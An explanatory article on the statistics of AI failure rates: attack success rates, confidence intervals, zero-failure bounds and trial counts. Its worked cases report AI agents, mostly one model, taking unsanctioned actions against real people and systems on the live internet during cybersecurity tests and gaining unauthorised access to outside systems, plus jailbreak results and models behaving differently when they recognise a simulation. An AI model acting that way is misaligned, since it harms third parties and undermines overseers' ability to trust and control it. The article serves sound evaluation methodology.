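# Reporting the Failure Rates of AI Systems: Sample Sizes, Controls, Confidence Intervals and Perfect Scores

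## What a failure rate counts

An AI system's failure rate is the share of trials in which it does something it should not. A chatbot might explain how to commit a crime, or an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own, using software tools) might act outside its task. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers publish these rates to support claims that a system is fit for release or that a new defence works. When someone is trying to make the system fail, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Benchmark scores are calculated in the same way, as the share of test items that a system solves.

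Failures have to be reported as a rate because AI systems behave partly at random. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Over several hundred tokens, these random choices can lead the same request to a refusal on one try and full compliance on the next. A given input therefore has a probability of failure under given settings, and each response is one sample. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, objects that evaluators still often treat language models as deterministic functions. It also lists sources of variation other than sampling, including the hardware, the environment in which an agent works and the evaluation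 procedure. These remain even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token.

If a system complies with a certain harmful request one time in five, a tester who tries the request once has an 80% chance of seeing a refusal, and may well record the system as safe on that point. A single trial is weak evidence in either direction. At 95% confidence, one refusal rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, and one compliance rules out only those below 5%.

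The probability also differs from one input to the next. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 sampling settings. The share of responses that complied stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual requests changed much more. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An average of 20% could come from a hundred requests that each succeed one time in five, or from twenty that always succeed and eighty that never do, and the difference would matter to an attacker.

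### Goals, attempts and denominators

A goal is one thing an attacker wants from the system, such as an answer to one harmful request. An attempt is one try at a goal, and it yields one response or, with an agent, one run. A judge decides whether each response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as checking for a certain phrase, or another model, and any of them can be wrong. The failure rate is the number of failures the judge marks divided by the number of cases in which the judge could have marked one.

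In an invented test, a model receives 100 harmful requests five times each and gives 500 responses. The judge marks 60 responses as failures, spread across 30 of the requests. The rate per attempt is 60 out of 500, or 12%. If each request is treated as an attacker's goal, and one success in five tries is enough to meet it, the rate per goal is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Researchers call both figures an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues think the term is misleading, because published ASRs reflect the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked, and a tester can raise the figure just by allowing more tries per goal. They also found that papers frequently leave the definition ambiguous and omit the calculation from the accompanying code, so a reader often cannot tell which figure is being reported.

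### Estimate and estimand

The 12% in the invented test describes 500 responses, but people want to know how the system would respond to other requests of that kind, or to the same requests tomorrow. Statisticians call the true failure rate for all such responses the estimand and the rate in the sample the estimate. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. It accounts only for random sampling error.

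What exactly is an ASR an estimate of? Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, answer with a framework from measurement theory in the social sciences. In their account three things fix the estimand:

- a success criterion *s*, which defines the responses that count as undesirable, as a perfect adjudicator would apply it;
- a distribution of goals *D*, which specifies the harmful requests of interest and how much weight each carries;
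- the conditions of attack *C*, meaning the attacker's information, resources and constraints, for instance whether he can work on the target system directly or must prepare the attack on another model and carry it over.

A rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single verdict completes the definition. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1 ],

where *P* is a request drawn from *D* and *L*(*P*) is the system's response to it under the conditions *C*. No tester can observe α. A tester has a finite list of *n* requests in place of the distribution and a fallible judge *J* in place of the criterion, and computes

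ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*L*(*Pᵢ*), *Pᵢ*).

The framework matters most when someone compares two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues start from a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Saying that more patients survived on the new treatment describes the trial. Saying that other patients would also do better on it is an inference, which needs statistics. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluation, which depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. Claims that one AI system is safer than another are also evaluations, though the evidence for them is often just two percentages.

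Their first requirement for a meaningful comparison is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the two estimands. Comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another fails this requirement, however many patients were in the trial. Some research on jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse) contains comparisons of this sort. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one, but the 89% was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, as chosen by a scoring model, and the 31% on a single response. The two percentages therefore don't show whether the gap reflects a better method or just more tries.

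The other requirement is measurement validity, which is how closely what the test measures matches the estimand. The judge may not follow the success criterion, and the requests may not reflect the goals of interest. Chouldechova and colleagues found the second problem in a study by Chu and colleagues, who had written 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories that providers' usage policies restrict. The study reported ASRs above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's prohibition. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Giving such tips is not a failure, and running more trials would have made the estimate more precise without fixing this problem.

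A precise definition also doesn't ensure that a failure rate counts real failures. The paper points out that one could define an undesirable response as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly.

The distribution of goals is probably the hardest part of the framework to put into practice. Testers rarely have data on what attackers ask for and how often, so they write a list of requests or borrow one. The failure rate then supports a claim about requests like those on the list, and any wider claim needs an argument that the list is representative.

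### A worked case: 122 runs of one challenge

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a case that shows how much a failure rate depends on its denominator. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no resulting real-world harm.

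Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5, which matches the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The percentages and intervals below are calculated from these counts using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

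| Models | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs (95% interval) | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% (4.5–14.4%) | 19 | 0.16 |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% (11.4–35.2%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% (0.5–14.5%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8.0%) | 0 | 0 |

The failure rate per run is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives an average of 0.156 actions per run. This is not a percentage of runs, because one run can contain several actions, and with busier agents the average could exceed 1. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions (89%), but its failure rate is the share of its own 43 runs that were affected, about 21%. The overall 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it doesn't describe any particular model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, a 21% failure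 rate would have produced about 26 affected runs.

The intervals are narrower than they should be. Wilson's formula is for independent trials, and these runs were not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also reports that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained line of activity by one agent. In some runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. The 21% figure was therefore measured on a particular mix of sound and faulty prompts, with open internet access and no filters. AISI declines to estimate a likelihood for other settings.

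A much higher figure for the same model appeared in October. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reported that when Anthropic restarted the most serious run from a particular point in its transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This is consistent with the 21%, which estimates how often a run, from its beginning, contains any unsanctioned action. The 83% estimates how often the model starts one specific attack once a run has reached the restart point, which most runs may never reach.

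Denominators can also grow when a search is widened. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, or one incident per 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from transcripts that the scan had missed, and describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others of similar severity. Four in 481 million is one per 120 million. This rate is about 2,500 times lower because the wider search included training environments, agent logs and many tests unrelated to hacking, where such an incident had little chance to occur. The search is good evidence that there were few other incidents to find, but the rate is close to useless as an estimate of how often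 a model with accidental internet access breaks into something during a hacking test.

### One case or a rate

Much testing looks for examples of failure rather than estimating a rate. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, began largely this way. Chouldechova and colleagues call its result in such cases an "existence proof" and exempt it from their requirements, because its value lies in finding a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. One confirmed case is enough to show that a system can behave in a certain way. AISI applies this standard in its report when it describes the behaviour as possible, sustained and new, and says that this alone warrants attention.

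AISI had to build a different test to learn how common the behaviour is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 varied simulated scenarios, gave eight recent models a cybersecurity challenge in each, and measured whether the model would attack parties unconnected with the challenge. Unlike the incident, this test has a defined set of situations and a criterion fixed for all models. However, a model may recognise a simulation and behave differently because of it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of a related set of experiments for that reason.

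A common argument in security holds that rates do not matter, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, can try again after each failure, and keeps whatever the success yields. A defender protecting a secret can stop 99 attempts out of 100 and still lose it. On this view, a defence with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% is broken, and so is one with an ASR of 30%.

This is a good reason to distrust a low average when a single success is enough to cause the harm and retrying is easy. But it changes the estimand to the probability of at least one success in as many attempts as the attacker can make. Two defences that can both fail may still differ enough on this measure to matter. With 100 independent tries, an attacker gets through 63% of the time against a defence that fails once in a hundred attempts, and 0.01% of the time against one that fails once in a million.

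A single example is also not enough to support several ordinary claims. If two systems have each failed once, we can't tell from that which is safer, so any claim that a new version is safer than the old one needs rates measured in the same way. Rates are also needed to estimate what an attack costs and whether the developer is likely to notice and close the account before it works. When there is no attacker, the number of failures depends on the volume of requests as well as the rate. A system that handles ten million requests a day and fails on one in 100,000 produces a hundred failures daily, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the failures are. Nor can a developer prove by example that an attack no longer works. Trials without a failure can only lower the upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the data.

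## Confidence intervals, including for zero failures

Almost any textbook method for calculating a confidence interval for a failure rate gives a sensible range when a system fails in, say, a third of trials. But safety tests often end with no failures or only failures, and the most common method doesn't give a sensible range in those cases.

### The usual interval

Score each trial 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not, and call the true failure rate *p*. A single score then has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of failures in *n* trials has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number of failures by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one:

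SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

Nobody knows *p*, so testers put the measured rate, written *p̂*, in its place. They then rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent scores follows roughly a normal, bell-shaped distribution. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the usual 95% interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n* ).

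Suppose a model complies with 30 out of 100 harmful requests. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 39%. Because the number of requests is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many requests. The trials also have to be independent. Five responses to each of the 100 requests are not 500 independent trials, so using 500 in the formula would make the interval too narrow.

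Suppose the model refuses all 100 requests. Then *p̂* and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula gives the same interval after five trials as after 5,000, and the interval also has zero width when every trial fails. When *p̂* is close to 0% or 100%, the interval can include impossible values. For example, one failure in 50 trials gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%.

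Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition. Medical researchers had met the same difficulty decades earlier. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the common approximate methods do not work when a trial has no adverse events, and that medical reports often omit the interval.

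### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The usual method goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the measured rate, as if that rate were the true one. Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but gives each candidate value of *p* its own standard error. The interval consists of every *p* that satisfies

(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*,

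where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving the quadratic equation gives the two limits:

[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The added terms move the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep its width above zero. With no failures, the interval runs from 0 to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²).

The 95% coverage of Wilson's method is approximate. Averaged over possible true rates, coverage is close to 95%, but it can be lower at particular rates. For example, with 50 trials and a true failure rate of 0.35%, the interval contains the true rate only about 84% of the time, because a single failure puts the lower limit above 0.35%. In a safety test, this error is less dangerous than the opposite one, because the interval overstates the failure rate rather than understating it.

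The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact binomial probabilities and no normal approximation. If *k* trials out of *n* are failures, the upper limit *p*ᵤ is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit *p*ₗ is the rate at which *k* or more would have that probability:

Pr[ *X* ≤ *k* | *p*ᵤ ] = 0.025 and Pr[ *X* ≥ *k* | *p*ₗ ] = 0.025,

where the probability of exactly *i* failures is C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials from *n*. With no failures the lower limit is 0, and with nothing but failures the upper limit is 1. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is. The cost is width, and Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative in practice.

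A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about *p* before the test. The convenient choice is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). It carries about as much information as *a* earlier failures and *b* earlier passes. After *k* failures in *n* new trials, the tester's belief becomes

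Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*),

which is called the posterior, and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles mark off a 95% credible interval. Setting *a* and *b* to 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the prior is right, the true rate lies in the credible interval with a probability of 95%. People often read an ordinary confidence interval this way too, but its 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many repeated tests.

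### How often the intervals are right

To compare the methods, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. They ran the simulation five times with different random seeds, and the results barely changed.

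With 100 trials, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. The bootstrap, a popular method that builds an interval by resampling the data thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. It doesn't help when the data contain no failures, because every resample also has none. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage even in small samples.

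Calculated exactly under the same assumptions, the average coverage of the usual interval is about 77% for ten trials and 50% for three. Most of the shortfall comes from samples with no failures or all failures, where the interval has zero width and so misses any true rate strictly between 0 and 100%. These samples make up 18% of ten-trial tests and 2% of hundred-trial tests.

The 92.5% figure is too optimistic for safety tests, where true failure rates are often low. If a system fails 1% of the time, 37% of hundred-trial tests will have no failures, and the usual interval will contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

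For a single failure rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. When they tested true rates clustered in one part of the range, which a uniform prior describes poorly, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank quickly as the number of trials grew.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with earlier advice from Anthropic about tests with tens or a few hundred questions, but agree that the usual interval works for benchmarks with thousands. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem and printing them in parentheses under each benchmark score. He regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for simple averages. His advice applies only to tests with a large number of questions, though one of his illustrations uses a coding benchmark with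 164, which is within the disputed range.

Small tests have become more common because experts have to write and check the questions. Bowyer and colleagues cite FrontierMath, which has about 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. They decline to name a sample size above which the usual interval is safe. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse in large samples, so a tester never has to decide whether *n* is large enough.

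Calculating both intervals for a few results shows how much depends on the choice:

| Result | Rate | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21.0% to 39.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% |
| 137 of 164 | 83.5% | 77.9% to 89.2% | 77.1% to 88.4% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27.2% to 32.8% | 27.2% to 32.9% |
| 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0.05% to 0.73% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% |

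For 137 correct answers out of 164, the usual limits differ from Wilson's by less than one percentage point, which would rarely change a conclusion. With 1,000 trials and a rate of 30%, they are practically the same. But with only two failures in 1,000 trials, the usual upper limit is a third lower than Wilson's. The number of failures, or of passes if those are rarer, is therefore a better guide than the number of trials to whether the usual limits are adequate. Miller's advice suits large benchmarks with scores well away from 0 and 100%, but not rare failures.

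### No failures in *n* trials

The upper bound for a test without failures takes only a few lines to derive. If the true failure rate is *p*, each trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean test only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

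Taking logarithms turns the first equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Its origin is unknown, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It became widely known through a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

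Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell the example from that paper. A contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer, was known to cause a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, so zero reactions in 167 patients was compatible with a risk twelve times that of the old agent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in their series of operations, and recommended it for more than 30 patients because the approximation is rough below that.

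| Result | Exact one-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Compatible with a failure rate as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 1 in 4 |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 1 in 17 |
| 0 of 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 1 in 167 |
| 0 of 15,000 | 0.020% | 0.020% | 1 in 5,000 |

Even a defence that stops 15,000 independent attacks could still fail once in 5,000.

The bounds in the table are one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is at the upper end. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and can't be too high, so the upper limit is a 97.5% bound, at roughly 3.7/*n*. In AISI's hacking challenge, five of the models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs. The two-sided Wilson upper limit is 8.0% and the exact one-sided bound is 6.6%. Testers can report either if they say which one it is. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*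 recommends the exact expression because it works at any confidence level, and some readers may want more than 95%. At 99%, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6.

For 0 failures in 50 trials, the methods give these upper limits:

| Method | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Usual interval | 0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, one-sided | 5.7% |
| Exact bound, one-sided | 5.8% |
| Rule of three, one-sided | 6.0% |
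| Bayesian, uniform prior, two-sided | 7.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 7.1% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 7.1% |

Apart from the usual interval, the methods nearly agree when one-sided limits are compared with one-sided limits and two-sided with two-sided. The Bayesian figures, however, depend on the uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is also common and lowers the one-sided limit from 5.7% to 3.8%, while Beta(0, 0) lowers it to zero. All three priors are generally considered neutral, and they give similar answers when the data contain plenty of failures and passes. Winkler and colleagues show that their answers differ when there are no failures.

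Winkler and colleagues also think these priors are unrealistic, because each gives a 50% chance to a failure rate above one half, which nobody would believe of a new contrast agent. They prefer a prior that reflects real knowledge. For the new agent, they chose one with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. With this prior, the upper limit after 167 patients without a reaction is 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the 1.8% from the rule of three.

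An AI developer could likewise base a prior on the failure rate of an earlier model. But most of the reassurance would then come from the prior, and a reader who doubts that the new model behaves like the old one has no reason to accept it. For a published safety claim, a bound calculated from the trials alone is easier to defend. The developer can also report the Bayesian figure next to it and explain the prior.

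An upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. Using that bound as the actual rate gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, about a third of the 5.3% given by their own best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000.

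Forecasts of how often a deployed system will fail need the same care. If a service handles ten million requests a day and they resemble those in the test, 15,000 trials without a failure are compatible with up to 2,000 failures a day, though the expected number may be far lower.

### Fifty successes in fifty attacks

By symmetry, the same formulas give a lower limit when every trial is a failure. At the end of January 2025, researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese developer (Fortune, 2025). According to Cisco, the team drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests, and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each. Software looked for refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The algorithm succeeded on all 50 prompts, an attack success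 rate of 100%. This rate is per prompt, so it does not mean that every attempt worked.

When the algorithm succeeds on 50 out of 50 prompts, the usual interval is 100% to 100%, but the two-sided Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both start at about 93%. The result is therefore compatible with the algorithm failing against R1 on as many as 7% of such prompts. If the claim concerns only the 400 prompts in HarmBench, the lower limit rises slightly, to 374 prompts (93.5%), because the team had already tested an eighth of the 400.

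A range of 93% to 100% is still damning, but the uncertainty matters more when someone ranks R1 against other models. Futurism gives Meta's Llama 3.1 an attack success rate of 96% in the same test, or 48 of 50 prompts, so the two models differ by only two blocked prompts. If the models were equally easy to break, two blocks would both come from the same model about half the time by chance. Capacity reports a much lower rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1, and the Wilson interval for that rate, 16% to 40%, is far below R1's.

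*Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports similar results for the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with low-skill attackers succeeding 98 to 100% of the time in every category of harm tested. With 50 prompts, the difference between 98% and 100% would be a single response.

### What no interval covers

The intervals in this section account only for chance in sampling, not for flaws in the trials or errors in the judge's verdicts. Cisco's 93% can be generalized to the rest of HarmBench because the team picked its prompts at random from that list. Drawing more prompts from HarmBench can't show whether it resembles what real attackers ask for.

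Errors by the judge do not widen the interval either. If a judge counts any cooperative answer as a success, 50 out of 50 may include replies that would be useless to a criminal. If it overlooks one kind of failure, it can report 0 out of 50 for a system that fails in that way every time. Drug researchers face the same problem with side effects that nobody looked for. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

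Untested attacks are mainly a problem for results with zero failures. The 5.8% bound for 0 out of 50 applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a different technique may have a completely different success rate. A stronger attack might succeed every time against a system that stopped 50 weak ones. Cisco's 100% attack success rate is less affected, because a stronger attack could not have lowered it.

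## How many trials a claim needs

The formula for a test without failures also works in reverse. A tester can choose the claim first and then calculate how many trials would support it. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed to claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below *p*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up. For a claim of "below 1%" this gives 299 trials. Each further zero costs about ten times as many, in line with the rule of three.

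A single failure raises the price. The tester now has to ask how often a system with failure rate *p* would produce one failure or none, so the condition becomes

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05.

For 1%, the smallest *n* that satisfies it is 473.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
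| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

These are the smallest tests that can support each claim, and a system for which the claim is true may still not pass. A system that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. For a system that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the claimed rate, the chance is 74%. If the tester plans 473 trials from the start and allows one failure, that second system's chance of passing rises to 92%, so the larger test is often the better choice.

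### Adding trials after a failure

Extending a test after a failure raises the risk of a false claim, because it gives the system a second chance to pass. Suppose the tester plans 299 trials and one of them fails. The tester then runs another 174 and, if they all pass, reports one failure in 473 and claims a rate below 1%. A system whose true rate is exactly 1% passes the first test 5.0% of the time and passes only after the extension another 2.6% of the time, so the risk of a false claim is 7.6%. A further extension to 628 trials, with two failures allowed, raises the risk to 9.3%. With no limit on the extensions, a system at exactly 1% would eventually pass.

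Statisticians call it optional stopping when a tester uses the results so far to decide when to stop. The 95% in a confidence interval applies to a procedure in which the results don't influence the number of trials. One failure in 473 supports the claim if the tester had planned 473 trials, but not if the tester stopped there because the figures looked good enough. The counts are the same in both cases, so the tester has to state the plan.

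The same restriction applies to more elaborate methods. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. The method lets the tester draw more samples for some prompts than for others, but the tester must decide this from the prompts alone, because adjusting the number of samples to the responses already seen would invalidate the guarantee.

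Sequential designs correct for the extra looks by including them in the calculation. In the simplest, a two-stage plan, the tester claims a rate below 1% if the first 350 trials are clean. If exactly one of them fails, the tester continues to 514 trials in total and makes the claim only if there is no second failure. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.98% chance of passing under this plan.

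Other designs let the tester check the results after every trial. One of them, based on work by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, keeps a running score of how many times more probable the results would be at a failure rate of 0.1% than at 1%. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by ten. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the tester checks. The tester can therefore stop when the score reaches 20 and claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes 332 trials with no failures, 587 with one and 842 with two. The design needs 11% more trials than a fixed plan if there are no failures, and 24% more if there is one. The tester must choose the 0.1% rate in advance.

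### Telling two rates apart

Many safety claims compare two systems, for instance a model with and without a new defence. The number of trials then depends on power, the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. For two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials needed for each system is approximately

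*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell 10% from 5%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.0475 and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 430 trials per system.

With only 100 trials per system, power falls to about 27%, so the study would miss the improvement almost three times out of four. Any statistically significant improvement it did find would be an overestimate, because the observed difference has to be at least 7 percentage points to be significant and the true difference is 5.

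When failure rates are low, comparing two systems takes far more trials than showing that one system's rate is below a given level. If no failures occur, 3/*p* trials are enough to show that a rate is below *p*, but showing that a defence has halved a failure rate of *p* takes roughly 47/*p* trials per system. Distinguishing 1% from 0.5% therefore takes about 4,700 trials per system.

Miller gives a version of the formula for two models that answer the same questions. Comparing their answers question by question reduces the number of trials needed. In his example, detecting a gap of three percentage points takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. He also rearranges the formula to find the smallest difference that a benchmark of fixed size can detect. With 198 questions and one answer per question from each model, that difference is about 13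 percentage points. A tester who learns this beforehand may decide that the benchmark isn't worth running.

Ten runs per version can be too few to establish that a model has improved, as AISI's results with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026 show. An earlier version of the model finished 3 of 10 runs on a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent has to attack, and a later version finished 6 of 10. If the version made no difference and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as three to six would occur 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.37).

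The results don't rule out an improvement either. An interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from a decline of 12 percentage points to a gain of 60. Since the earlier version finished 3 of its 10 runs, the later one would have had to finish at least 9 of 10 for the difference to be significant. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each version would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. About 40 runs of each would raise that to 80%. Other evidence, such as how far the agents got in the unfinished runs, might show an improvement with fewer runs.

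Optional stopping distorts comparisons as well. A tester who compares two identical systems at five evenly spaced points during a study, and stops as soon as a test is significant at the 5% level, will report a false difference about 14% of the time. Requiring a *p*-value below about 1.6% at each point brings the overall risk back to 5%.

### How low the rate has to be

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends partly on how many times people will use the system. At ten million uses a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means about a hundred failures a day, but a test of 3,000 trials would have a 97% chance of finding none.

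By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3*N* trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system will average fewer than one failure in *N* uses. If *N* is one day's traffic, the test needs about three days' worth. If even a single failure would be intolerable, the test must be much larger. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any failure in *N* uses is at most 5%, the tester needs about 58*N* trials without a failure.

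Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends that figure as reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. However, it is difficult to show that a system meets this requirement.

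*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1,141,550 years on average with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing at 95% confidence that the chance of failure is no higher than that would take three times as long, even if nothing failed.

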